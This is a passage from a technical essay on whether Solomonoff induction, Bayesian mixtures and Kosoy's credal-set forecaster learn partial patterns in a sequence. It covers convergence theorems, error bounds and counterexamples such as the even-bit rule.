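A sceptic can reply that the Solomonoff prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and that using the pattern makes a program shorter. Suppose no program can compress the 1,000 odd bits among the first 2,000 bits. A program that stores all 2,000 bits is about 2,000 bits long. A program that stores only the odd bits and prints 0 at every even place is about 1,000 bits long, so it has roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. After 2,000 bits, programs that print 0 at the next even place should have most of the weight.

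This comparison leaves out the strongest competing programs. One could store the odd bits, print 0 at the first 999 even places and print 1 at the next. It needs only enough extra bits to specify where the exception comes, perhaps 10 or 20. Such programs lose weight in the long run, because later places generally take more bits to specify. But the odd bits could themselves indicate the place. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of odd bits that spell out in Morse code that the next even bit will be an exception. A program that prints 1 after such a message needs no extra bits to specify the place. It is ruled out when the message proves false, but the next message can use a different code, to which some other program responds.

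We can prove only a weaker version of the sceptic's reply. Let h be a history that ends just before an even place, and write h0 and h1 for h followed by 0 or 1. We can turn any program that prints h1 into one that prints h0 by adding an instruction to replace every even bit with 0. The instruction takes a fixed number of bits, c, so M(h0) is at least 2⁻ᶜ times M(h1). Mnorm therefore gives the next 0 a probability of at least 1/(1 + 2ᶜ). If c is 20, this lower bound is about one in a million, and it stays the same however many zeros the learner has seen.

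So the reply shows that the learner can never rule out the pattern, but not that the learner's probability for the next 0 approaches 1. Marcus Hutter posed the general question in 2004, and experts could not answer it for six years.

### Mnorm learns every computable sub-pattern

Lattimore and colleagues describe a sub-pattern by a function f that takes the history so far and returns 0, 1 or, when it makes no prediction, a blank. They require f to be total and computable, which means that some program computes it and halts on every possible history, including those that never occur. Their main theorem is that if f makes infinitely many predictions on an infinite sequence and all of them are correct, then the probability that Mnorm gives to the correct bit converges to 1 at the places where f makes a prediction, even if the other bits are arbitrary.

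The proof compares M with a second quantity, m. M(x) is the probability that a random program's output begins with x, and m(x) is the probability that a random program prints exactly x and then halts. The programs used to define m are self-delimiting, meaning that each program itself determines where it ends. No such program is the beginning of another, so the values of m(x) over all finite strings x add up to at most one.

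For the rule that every even bit is 0, the argument has four steps.

1. Attach a monitor to the universal computer that halts it as soon as a 1 appears at an even place. A program whose output would have begun with h1 now prints exactly h1 and halts, so it has become self-delimiting. The universal computer can imitate the monitored one at the cost of a fixed number of extra bits. Therefore M(h1) ≤ C·m(h1), where the constant C does not depend on h.

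2. A program that prints h1 and halts becomes one that prints h0 and halts if we add an instruction to flip the last bit. Therefore m(h1) ≤ D·m(h0), for another constant D.

3. The probability that Mnorm gives to a 1 is M(h1) divided by M(h0) + M(h1), which is at most M(h1)/M(h0). By the first two steps, this is at most CD·m(h0)/M(h0).

4. Along every infinite sequence, the ratio m(x)/M(x) tends to zero as x runs through longer and longer beginnings of the sequence. Each h0 is a beginning of the actual sequence, so the probability of a 1 tends to zero.

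The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. A program that stops after exactly x has to contain information about where to stop, which a program that carries on doesn't need. For example, one short program prints zeros forever, so M stays above a fixed positive number on every string of zeros. The values of m on these strings add up to at most one, so they must shrink to zero as the strings get longer, and the ratio m/M shrinks to zero with them. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that this ratio shrinks to zero along every sequence, but they did not publish the proof.

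Andreev and Kumok, who had a copy of the unpublished note, point out in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014) that the ratio does not shrink on every long string. On a string of n zeros followed by a single 1, it stays roughly constant, because a program can use the 1 as a sign to stop. But no sequence can begin with two different strings of this kind, so these strings do not contradict the theorem.

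A program that breaks the rule is thus like a program that has to stop. Up to the exception, it must print the same odd bits as the programs that keep the rule, and it must also contain information about where the exception comes. A false message in the odd bits can supply that information once, but the theorem implies that no sequence of odd bits can keep supplying it to programs short enough to hold Mnorm's error above any fixed level.

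For other rules, the monitor runs f on each successive history and halts the machine at the first wrong bit. If f failed to halt on some history, the monitor could run forever. Lattimore and colleagues therefore needed a second theorem to relax the requirement, so that f only has to halt on every beginning of the actual sequence. An example is a sequence that lists computer programs, each followed by the first bit of its own output. The rule predicts that bit by running the program. It would never return an answer for a program with no output, but Mnorm still learns it on sequences where every listed program prints something.

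### The probability that the sequence stops

The same paper shows that M can fail without normalisation. It constructs a sequence in which each even bit copies the bit before it, but M's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1.

The failure comes from programs that stop producing output. Their share of the weight is in effect the probability that M assigns to the sequence ending. This probability tends to zero on a computable sequence, but not on some uncomputable ones. Lattimore and colleagues first build a finite string z after which M assigns a probability of almost 1 to the sequence ending.

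They choose a number n and start with z as the empty string. They approximate M from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. As soon as the approximation shows that M gives a one-bit extension of z a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, they extend z with the other bit. Each step abandons a branch with a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, and the probabilities of these branches add up to at most 1, so z stops growing after fewer than 2ⁿ steps. At that point, neither extension of z has a probability above 2⁻ⁿ.

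But z itself is fairly probable, because a program that contains n can carry out the whole construction, and encoding n takes about 2 log₂ n bits. This program prints z and then searches forever for an event that never occurs. With n = 30, and ignoring fixed constants, M assigns z a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰ and its two extensions a combined probability of at most 2⁻²⁹. The chance that another bit follows z is therefore at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about two in a million.

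Next, they string together infinitely many such pieces, each with an n large enough to outweigh the bits needed to describe the pieces before it. On the resulting sequence, M's probability that the sequence is about to end comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. Finally, they write every bit twice. A program that prints the first k bits of the original sequence and stops is easy to change into one that prints the doubled sequence and stops just before the kth copy. So at infinitely many even places, M assigns at least some fixed positive probability to the sequence ending. The construction also works if we write a 0 after each bit instead of a copy, so M can also fail on the rule that every even bit is 0.

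None of this reserved probability goes to the wrong bit. M never gives a bit a higher probability than Mnorm does, so M's probability for the wrong bit also tends to zero. Lattimore and colleagues note that M's probability for the right bit stays above some positive constant. A learner that guesses the more probable bit would therefore make only finitely many mistakes at the even places with either predictor.

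Normalising amounts to telling the learner, at every step, that another bit is coming. Solomonoff used and defended this version, but most later researchers have worked with M because it is technically more convenient and the difference seldom matters. Convenience is no reason to prefer M here, since its forecasts are no easier to approximate than Mnorm's. The failure may also depend on how one defines M. Lattimore and colleagues define it by running random programs on a universal computer. A more general definition admits any predictor of the same type that matches all the others up to a constant factor. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, think the failure occurs for some of these predictors but not all.

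### How fast the errors shrink

The 2011 theorem does not establish how long Mnorm takes to learn a sub-pattern. When a k-bit program prints the entire sequence, the differences between 1 and the probability M assigns to each correct bit add up to at most about k ln 2, or 0.69k, over the infinite sequence. Lattimore and colleagues suggested that a similar bound might hold for sub-patterns, with the total error at the predicted places limited by a multiple of the length of the shortest program for f.

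The 2011 proof bounds each error by a constant times m(x)/M(x), a ratio that tends to zero on every sequence. Andreev and Kumok found the first sign of trouble when they constructed a sequence along which these ratios have an infinite sum. Without a new idea, the proof could not show that the total error is finite.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov have shown that the suggested bound is false, even for the rule that every even bit is 0. For infinitely many lengths N, there is a string of N bits that obeys the rule and on which Mnorm's errors at the even places add up to at least a constant times log N/(log log N)². That sum grows without limit, though perhaps very slowly, so no finite bound on the learner's total loss at the even places holds for every choice of the odd bits.

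They also proved that the total error cannot grow much faster than this. For a rule with a k-bit program, the total over the first N bits is at most a constant times k²2ᵏ(log N · log log N)². The sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most a constant times k⁴4ᵏ. Because this sum is finite, the errors must tend to zero, which gives a second proof that Mnorm learns every total computable sub-pattern. Unlike the first, this proof does not rely on the 2010 proof, of which Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version.

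Their argument uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob, on the tree of all finite strings. Alice places weights on strings, up to a total of 1. Her weight on a string represents the probability that a program keeps the rule that far and breaks it at the next bit. Bob sends one unit of flow down from the empty string and divides it among the branches. His flow represents a predictor that always keeps the rule. Both players may add to what they have placed but may never remove any of it. Bob tries to keep the ratio of Alice's weight to his own flow small along every path.

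Bob picks a number C and waits until C strings on a single path have ratios above 1/C. He then sends more flow down that path until one of the ratios falls to 1/C. Each extra unit of flow lowers the excess of Alice's weight by 1/C at each of C strings, or one unit in total, so Bob never needs more than one unit of flow. As a result, fewer than C strings on any path have a ratio above 1/C. Ranked by size, the ratios fall off roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these numbers is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite. An algorithm can carry out Bob's strategy, so his flow is one of the hypotheses in M, and Mnorm's errors are at most a constant multiple of Bob's ratios. That multiple grows exponentially with the length of the rule, which produces the factor of 4ᵏ. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound that grows more slowly with k is possible.

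For classification, they found a better bound. Suppose a learner receives arbitrary inputs and must predict a label for each, and a k-bit program computes the correct labels within a known time limit. Then the sum of the squared errors on the labels is at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴. Their example is a learner that sorts video files into colour and black-and-white. The bound depends only on the classifier, which is simple even though any realistic distribution over films would be enormously complex.

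A predictor that Bauwens and Kuznetsov call online algorithmic probability does better still. It is a universal mixture that assigns probabilities only to the labels and takes the inputs as given. Its total loss is therefore just its loss on the labels, and the usual bound for mixtures limits the sum of its errors to about k ln 2, however an adversary picks the inputs. For the sequence with zeros at the even places, we would treat each odd bit as an input. Much of Mnorm's difficulty with the even bits thus comes from having to forecast the odd ones as well. But a learner can use online algorithmic probability only if it has been told which bits it needs to predict, and Mnorm needs no such information.

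We cannot work out how long to wait for accurate predictions just from knowing that M's total error is finite. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), on a computable sequence, the probability M gives the correct bit at time t falls short of 1 by at least a constant times 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints a number that is at least t. Very short programs can print enormous numbers, so K grows extremely slowly. M's error therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

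### Random patterns and partial rules

Lattimore and colleagues also asked whether their theorem extends to random rules. For example, if each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, independently of everything else, and the odd bits remain arbitrary, does Mnorm's forecast for the even bits converge to 0.9? The proof for deterministic rules doesn't apply, because no single bit can violate a random rule, so the monitor never halts the machine.

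*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* conjectures that the answer is yes but that a proof would be hard. Another post, *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*, describes a similar problem in which the patterned bits are fair coin flips and an adversary chooses the bits between them by uncomputable means. It asks whether the forecasts for the coin flips converge to 1/2. Even this case appears to be open.

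Kusum settled the question for a different predictor, the reflective-oracle version of Solomonoff's mixture, which belongs to its own hypothesis class. The argument compares this predictor with a hypothesis that gives 0 a probability of 0.9 at every even place and copies the predictor's forecasts at every odd place. This hypothesis is also in the class, because hypotheses in the class can use the predictor's forecasts. The two make the same forecasts at the odd places, so they incur the same loss there, whatever the odd bits are. Their total losses therefore differ only because of the even places, and by at most the number of bits needed to state the rule, plus a constant. It follows that, with probability one, the predictor's forecasts at the even places converge to 0.9.

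For a deterministic rule, the same argument shows that the predictor's total log loss at the patterned places, over the infinite sequence, is at most the length of the rule plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved this kind of bound impossible for Mnorm. The argument does not carry over to an ordinary Solomonoff mixture because no ordinary program generates the mixture's forecasts, so the comparison hypothesis may not be on the mixture's list of hypotheses. Kusum states that the result leaves the question open for the ordinary predictor.

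The last question from 2011 concerns partial rules, which express "no prediction" by running forever instead of returning a blank. Consider the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth computer program halts and 0 if it does not. A partial rule can run the nth program and predict a 1 if the program halts. This rule is right whenever it answers, and it never answers at the zeros. No total rule can predict every 1 and return a blank at every 0, because it would have to determine which programs never halt. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their theorem fails for partial rules in general. Bauwens and Kuznetsov and Kusum all assume total rules, and the question appears to still be open.

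### What remains of the claim

The claim that motivates infra-Bayesianism is false as usually stated. Mnorm learns that every even bit is 0, whatever the odd bits are. M may fail to converge, but only because it assigns some probability to the sequence ending, which never happens. A learner that knows the sequence will continue can disregard that probability.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defends the weaker claim that a universal theory of learning should make such a simple fact obvious, whereas here it is a hard theorem. By itself, this objection is about the proof, not the forecasts. But it is somewhat more serious because there is no such result for random patterns, and most regularities outside mathematics have exceptions. If an adversary picks the odd bits, nobody yet knows whether Mnorm learns that the even bits are 0 nine times out of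 ten. A theory whose hypotheses are sets can state that rule directly and leave the odd bits open, and a later section covers what such a theory can prove about the rule.

Nothing ensures that Mnorm's forecasts for the odd bits are sensible. The choice of universal computer can affect them permanently. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Poor forecasts for the odd bits do no harm if only the even bits matter, but they could harm an agent whose decisions depend on both. The 2011 theorem also covers only learners that watch a sequence without influencing it. The post on performance guarantees leaves open whether an agent that chose its actions with a Solomonoff prior would learn equally simple facts, because the prospect of a large future reward might keep it acting on unlikely hypotheses.

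The positive theorem also depends on how much the Solomonoff prior includes. For every program that breaks the rule, the proof needs altered versions that halt at the exception or flip the last bit. The prior includes all of them because, on a universal computer, each is only a fixed number of bits longer than the original program. No algorithm can compute Mnorm, so any learner that can be run has a more limited set of hypotheses, which may lack these versions. A hypothesis in that set that has the odd bits built in but forecasts the even bits poorly can outweigh every hypothesis that predicts the zeros correctly.

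## Bayesian mixtures that never learn a simple pattern

A Bayesian mixture of only two hypotheses can forecast a simple pattern badly forever, even if one of them predicts the pattern perfectly. This section starts with a simpler failure, in which every hypothesis is poor.

### A coin with doubling runs

Laplace's rule comes from averaging over every possible bias of a coin. If f is the chance of heads, a particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability fʰ(1 − f)ᵗ. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* shows that the average of this probability over all f from 0 to 1 is h!t!/(h + t + 1)!. The probability that the next flip is heads is the average for the sequence with one more head divided by the average for the original sequence, which equals (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

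For the doubling runs in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the forecasts at the start of each new run are as follows:

| Run just ended | Heads so far | Tails so far | Next run | Probability given to its first flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0 | 2 tails | 0.333 |
| 2 tails | 1 | 2 | 4 heads | 0.400 |
| 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 8 tails | 0.333 |
| 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 16 heads | 0.353 |
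| 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 32 tails | 0.333 |
| 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 64 heads | 0.338 |

The rule predicts worst at the start of each run. After the 16 heads, the learner assigns heads a higher probability than tails until 11 tails have evened the count. It favours the wrong side for about the first third of every run, and each of these stretches is about twice as long as the one before.

By the end of the tenth run, after 1,023 flips, the learner's total log loss is about 944 bits. If it had given every flip a probability of 1/2, it would have lost 1,023 bits, only about 79 more. Yet it has done almost as well as its best hypothesis, a coin with a 1/3 chance of heads, which loses about 939 bits. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, but the learner is 95% sure that the chance of heads lies between 0.30 and 0.36.

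A better list of hypotheses solves the problem. Suppose the learner instead assumes that each flip repeats the one before it with some fixed, unknown probability, and estimates that probability with Laplace's rule. The first 1,023 flips contain only nine changes, so the total loss drops to about 82 bits, and the learner gives the next flip a 99% chance of repeating the last. It still mispredicts the first flip of each run. The Solomonoff prior eventually predicts those flips too, because a short program prints the whole sequence.

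### Two true patterns and no winner

In the LessWrong post *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) claimed that the Solomonoff prior would quickly become certain of a pattern in the even bits of a sequence, however hard the odd bits were to predict. In a comment, Vanessa Kosoy asked which results this relied on. She knew of the theorem by Lattimore and colleagues, but it covers only bits that earlier bits determine. For example, she knew of no proof that the prior gives two future bits the same probability in advance when a rule makes them equal.

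cousin_it withdrew the claim, which had rested on an idea that seemed obvious. If a prior gives some probability to a hypothesis, and every bit agrees with that hypothesis, then surely its posterior probability should rise to 1. cousin_it then found a simple counterexample.

A Bayesian learner gives a weight of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses. Under EVEN, every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips. Under ODD, every odd-numbered bit is 0 and the even-numbered bits are fair coin flips. The learner sees only zeros, starting with an odd-numbered bit.

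| | Weight of EVEN | Weight of ODD | Probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first bit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Before the second bit | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Before the third bit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The first 0 doubles the odds in favour of ODD, because ODD gave it probability 1 and EVEN gave it probability 1/2. The second 0 doubles the odds in favour of EVEN, which returns the weights to their starting values. The forecast that the next even bit is 0 therefore stays at 2/3 forever, even though every even bit has been 0 and EVEN implies that they always will be.

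By a theorem of Paul Lévy, the posterior probability of a statement such as "every even bit is 0" tends to 1 if the statement is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences that the mixture gives probability zero. The all-zero sequence is in that set. Both hypotheses remain possible after ten pairs of bits only if ten supposed coin flips all come up 0, so the learner initially gave a probability of 1/1,024 to still being undecided at that point.

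*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows that, under some conditions, a Bayesian expects the posterior to concentrate quickly. The paper therefore treats a posterior that stays spread out as a sign that the model is badly wrong. This sign would appear on the sequence of zeros but not on the doubling runs, where the learner's posterior was narrow but kept moving.

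Adding a third hypothesis, that every bit is 0, would also solve the problem. Even with a prior weight of 1/1,000, it would overtake the other two combined after ten pairs and outweigh them by about a thousand to one after twenty. The Solomonoff prior includes this hypothesis, so a mixture using that prior learns the sequence easily.

### Good forecasts that pay for bad ones

It is easy to include "every bit is 0" in a list of hypotheses, but harder to include the true sequence if the odd bits follow no computable rule. Suppose every even bit is 1 and the odd bits are arbitrary. EVEN now predicts that every even bit is 1 and treats the odd bits as fair coin flips. ODD has every odd bit built in and treats the even bits as fair coin flips.

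The arithmetic is the same as before, so with equal weights the forecast for the next even bit again stays at 2/3. If ODD starts with weight w and EVEN with 1 − w, the forecast is 1/(1 + w). With w = 0.01 the forecast is about 0.99, and no amount of data will reduce the small remaining error.

cousin_it gave a more general version. Take any prior P, and build a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones that P considers less likely. Then mix P equally with a hypothesis that has these odd bits built in and treats the even bits as coin flips. P gives each odd bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it can never be ahead of the other hypothesis at the end of a pair. Before each even bit, its weight is at most 1/3, and the mixture gives a 1 a probability of at most 2/3. If P gives the odd bits only 0.4 each, it falls behind by a factor of at least 1.25 in every pair.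 After twenty pairs, the mixture's forecast for the even bits is close to 1/2, even if P predicts them perfectly.

Scott Garrabrant, who was working on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, had already described a worse case in a comment on cousin_it's post. His hypothesis has the uncomputable odd bits built in and gains weight by predicting them. It then gives a 90% probability to the wrong value of an even bit, loses some of that weight, regains it on the odd bits and repeats the error.

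Suppose the hypothesis, called FAULTY here, makes this error at every fourth even place and correctly predicts all the other bits with certainty. Over a cycle of eight bits, FAULTY gives the actual bits a probability of 1/10, because of its error at one even bit. EVEN gives them a probability of 1/16, because it treats the four odd bits as coin flips. The odds of FAULTY relative to EVEN therefore grow by a factor of 16/10, or 1.6, in every cycle.

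A low prior weight only delays the result. Suppose FAULTY starts with a weight of 1/1,000 and EVEN has the rest:

| Cycle | Weight of FAULTY just before the fourth even bit | Probability that the mixture gives to the correct bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.915 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.528 |
| 15 | 0.920 | 0.172 |
| 20 | 0.992 | 0.107 |

The learner starts out almost certain of the right rule. But after 160 bits, all consistent with that rule, it gives every fourth even bit a probability of only about 0.1 of being 1, and it never recovers.

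FAULTY loses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to EVEN with each 90% error, and gains one bit on EVEN with each odd bit. It therefore still comes out ahead with one such error in every four pairs, but not with one in every three. Rarer errors can be more extreme. With one error in every ten pairs, FAULTY could give the correct bit a probability of 1/1,000 and still gain on EVEN.

### One score for all the bits

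These mixtures fail because they give each hypothesis a single score, the probability that it assigned to the whole sequence so far. Accurate predictions of the odd bits therefore offset errors on the even bits. If the learner computed its weights from the even bits alone, EVEN's weight would double relative to ODD's with every pair and grow tenfold relative to FAULTY's with every cycle. After ten pairs, a mixture of EVEN and ODD that started with equal weights would assign a 99.95% probability to the next even bit being 1.

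Giving each hypothesis a single score does no harm when the true source is on the list. No other hypothesis has a lower expected log loss than the true distribution on any bit, so none can expect to offset errors on some bits with gains on others. The mixture's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities, and *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* shows that the expected extra loss from basing decisions on these forecasts grows no faster than the square root of the loss that a predictor who knew the true probabilities would incur. EVEN lacks this guarantee because it wrongly treats the odd bits as coin flips, so a rival can predict them better.

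The problem can be severe when the bits that matter are a small part of the data. Suppose a learner sees images of handwritten digits, each followed by the correct label. A hypothesis that gives all ten labels the same probability loses about 3.3 bits on each label. It will still overtake a hypothesis that gets every label right if it predicts each image four bits better, out of perhaps several hundred.

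Statisticians have studied the same difficulty for independent observations. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* notes that, under fairly broad conditions, the posterior of a Bayesian with a wrong model concentrates around the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which is the average extra log loss over everything the model forecasts. By that standard FAULTY is better than EVEN. The paper also shows that a standard way of turning classifiers into probability distributions can make Bayesian classification perform worse than it should. People use Bayesian inference with wrong models all the time in classification, which is the paper's answer to the objection that nobody designed it for them.

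Joint scoring can also distort the forecasts of the individual hypotheses. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) describes an algorithm that answers mathematical yes-or-no questions before it has time to work them out. It draws random programs until it finds one that has answered every settled question correctly, then uses that program's next answer. Some of the questions are about whether an enormous number begins with the digit 1. About 30% of such numbers do, so a good method should say yes about 30% of the time.

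Suppose an early question asks whether two of these numbers, A and B, are alike, meaning that both begin with 1 or neither does. The sensible probability is 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%. By the time a program has to answer whether A begins with 1, it has had time to compute that B does. If the program said earlier that the two were alike, its best answer for A is now yes, because if A does not begin with 1, the algorithm will discard the program for its earlier answer anyway. If it said they were unlike, its best answer is no, for the same reason. So if 58% of the programs said the two were alike, 58% will now say that A begins with 1, when 30% should.

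Garrabrant had no written proof that the algorithm fails. In the discussion under his post, a commenter pointed out that programs might skew their guesses on the earlier question to avoid this result. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that the answers to the earlier question would then be wrong instead. The same commenter attributed the problem to Bayesian updating rewarding "a high joint score, not a high score on individual questions".

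### Why Mnorm escapes

Mnorm also scores every hypothesis on all the bits together, but the hypotheses on its list allow it to learn that the even bits are 1.

If no program prints the odd bits, then neither ODD nor FAULTY is on the list. A program can store incompressible odd bits, but storing them reduces its prior weight by about as much as predicting them increases its weight, so it has no surplus to offset errors at the even places. This account is rough, because partly compressible odd bits can help a program in less direct ways, which the full theorem has to rule out.

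If some program does print the odd bits, FAULTY is on the list, but so is REPAIRED, a program that runs FAULTY and changes its forecast for every even bit to 1. If this change makes the program 30 bits longer, REPAIRED starts with about a billionth of FAULTY's weight. The ratio of REPAIRED's weight to FAULTY's grows by a factor of 10 in every cycle, so REPAIRED overtakes FAULTY in the tenth.

Garrabrant made this point in a comment on cousin_it's post, writing that if Solomonoff's method gets such problems right, it does so because of the closure properties of its class of hypotheses, not because of how it combines them. A class is closed under an operation if applying the operation to any member gives another member. Here, the operation is correcting the even bits.

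Adding a single hypothesis can destroy this property. Take a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits always take the value to which Mnorm gives the lower probability. Mnorm learns the even bits. An equal mixture of Mnorm and FAULTY does not, because Mnorm gives each cycle of eight bits a probability of at most 1/16, while FAULTY gives it 1/10. The mixture ends up giving every fourth even bit a probability of about 0.1 of being 1. Adding REPAIRED with any positive weight makes the mixture learn the pattern again.

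Joint scoring also helps explain why Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no finite bound on Mnorm's total error at the even places, but found one for a universal mixture that takes the odd bits as given. A new odd bit leaves every weight in that mixture unchanged, so no hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the odd bits.

### Whether a good method must be approximately Bayesian

cousin_it replied to Garrabrant that his complaint was about Bayesian methods in general, not just Solomonoff's, and was reluctant to accept it because any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian.

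This reply has some merit. FAULTY loses 3.3 bits per cycle and EVEN loses 4, so a learner that weights all bits equally and must pick one of the two should pick FAULTY. The mixture in effect does this. But the mixture misses a much better option, which is to use FAULTY for the odd bits and EVEN for the even bits and so make no errors.

A Bayesian can include such combinations by keeping one set of weights for the odd bits and another for the even bits, and updating each set only on its own bits. This is a Bayesian mixture over pairs of hypotheses, one for the odd bits and one for the even bits, where each pair's prior weight is the product of its two hypotheses' weights. Two hypotheses with a weight of 1/2 each give four pairs with a weight of 1/4 each. Since one of these pairs predicts perfectly, the new mixture loses at most two bits over the whole infinite sequence. In the example with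 only zeros, one of the four pairs is the missing hypothesis that every bit is 0.

But the learner has to know in advance to separate the odd places from the even ones. Otherwise, it needs a combined hypothesis for every division of the places that might matter. With two hypotheses and 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which hypothesis to follow at each place. A prior can favour the simple divisions, as the Solomonoff prior does, but a learner with limited computing power can include only some of them. If it leaves out the division that matters, it may fail to learn a pattern that one of its hypotheses describes exactly.

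Garrabrant agreed that he was objecting to Bayes, but only for cases in which the prior gives the real world probability zero. He considered mathematics such a case because it is too complicated for any hypothesis in a workable method to predict in full. He preferred logical induction, which he had helped develop. In that method, a hypothesis can be shown to be reliable on a sub-pattern alone, and adding uncomputable hypotheses does not spoil the forecasts for that sub-pattern. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster likewise tests an incomplete model only on the predictions that the model makes.

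## Forecasting when the hypothesis is a set

Let S again be the credal hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Suppose S is on a countable list of sets, meaning a list we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kosoy's 2017 theorem implies that a single forecaster can learn every set on the list that contains the true source, including S if S contains it.

### Convergence to every true set

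After each observation, Kosoy's forecaster gives a probability distribution over the whole infinite sequence that agrees with the observations so far. To compare this forecast with a set M, we need to know what M implies after a given history. If each observation has only finitely many possible values, we can condition every distribution in M that gave the history a positive probability, then add the limits of the resulting distributions to the set. Conditioning each distribution separately caused trouble in the coin game, but it does no harm here because the forecaster takes no actions and so has no plan to abandon.

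The theorem states that for any countable list of sets, there is a forecaster such that, if the source belongs to a set M on the list, the distance between the forecast and the conditioned version of M tends to zero with probability one. This holds even if an adversary picks the source from M after studying the forecaster. If several sets on the list contain the source, the forecast converges to the conditioned version of each.

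For S, this means that the forecaster's probability that the next even bit is 0 tends to 1, as does Mnorm's. The theorem also covers random rules. If each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, whatever came before, and the odd bits are arbitrary, the forecasts for the even bits converge to 0.9. Nobody has proved this for Mnorm. There are only countably many programs, so one list can include every total computable rule of this kind, though no algorithm can produce that list.

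The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. Kosoy's proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but doesn't give an algorithm for computing its forecasts.

### How far ahead the forecasts are reliable

Kosoy measures the distance between two forecasts μ and ν with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric,

d(μ, ν) = the largest possible value of E_μ[f] − E_ν[f],

where f ranges over payoffs that depend on the future sequence. The size of f plus its steepness may be at most 1. Steepness is the most that f can change between two sequences, relative to the distance between them. In Kosoy's main example, two sequences are at distance 1 if they first differ at the next bit, 1/2 if they first differ at the bit after that, 1/4 at the one after that, and so on. Errors about the distant future therefore count for little. Suppose a forecast obeys S except that it gives one even bit a 10% chance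 of being 1. If that bit comes next, the forecast is about 0.067 away from S. If it comes ten places later, the distance is about 0.0001.

Kosoy restarts this measurement at every step, so the next bit always counts most. If the measurement always started from the first bit, any two forecasts that agreed on a long history would be close, and every forecaster would satisfy the theorem.

This convergence is weaker than merging of opinions, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved for Bayesians in 1962. If the true distribution has positive prior weight, a Bayesian's forecasts converge to it in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. These events include ones about the whole infinite future, such as "every even bit from now on will be 0".

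A forecaster can satisfy the theorem and still always give probability zero to every even bit being 0. One example is a forecaster that, after n bits, is certain that the next n even bits will be 0 and that the even bit after those will be 1. Its distance from S shrinks to zero in the theorem's metric but stays at 1 in total variation. A Bayesian with the true distribution on its list could not keep making this error.

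Kosoy allows a different metric at each step, so we can ask for forecasts that are reliable over increasingly long periods. For example, at step n we can give the next n² bits equal weight. But the forecaster depends on which metrics we choose, and no choice covers the whole infinite future at once.

### A market that nobody can beat

Kosoy's forecaster works like a bookmaker who sets prices so that the gamblers as a group can't make a profit. Suppose the gamblers are betting on a single bit, and let p be the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 1. Each gambler announces how many tickets to buy or sell at every possible price, and the number changes continuously with the price. If the gamblers would buy as many tickets as they sell at some price, the bookmaker picks that price. If they would buy more than they sell at every price, the bookmaker sets p = 1, where buying a ticket can't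 make a profit. If they would sell more than they buy at every price, the bookmaker sets p = 0, where selling a ticket can't make a profit.

Suppose Alice bets that the even bits are 0 and sells p tickets at price p. Bob thinks a 1 is at least as likely as a 0 and buys 0.5 − p tickets whenever p is below 0.5. On each even bit, their orders balance at p = 0.25, where Alice sells Bob a quarter of a ticket for $0.0625. The bit is always 0, so Alice keeps the money. If Bob started with $1, he is broke after sixteen even bits. The price then falls to 0, which is the correct forecast.

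In the general case, gamblers can bet on any continuous function of the whole future sequence. The forecaster then needs a distribution that gives weight only to the outcomes that are best for the gamblers as a group, and a fixed-point theorem ensures that one exists. The price of the group's combined bet is its expected value under this forecast, which equals the most the bet can pay, so the group can't gain whatever happens.

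For each set M and each tolerance ε, Kosoy adds a gambler who bets only when the forecast is more than ε away from M. Since M is convex, the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees a bet that is worth more under every distribution in M than under the forecast. If the source is in M, the gambler's expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. The gambler also waits until earlier bets have nearly settled before making new ones, so if it keeps betting substantial amounts, its profit grows without limit with probability one.

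But each gambler can win only a finite amount. Kosoy gives each one a limited budget and scales the budgets so that their sum is finite, even with infinitely many gamblers. Since the group never gains, no gambler can win more than the others can lose. The forecast therefore can't keep straying from M by clearly more than ε. Kosoy includes a gambler for each of ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the distance between the forecast and M must go to zero.

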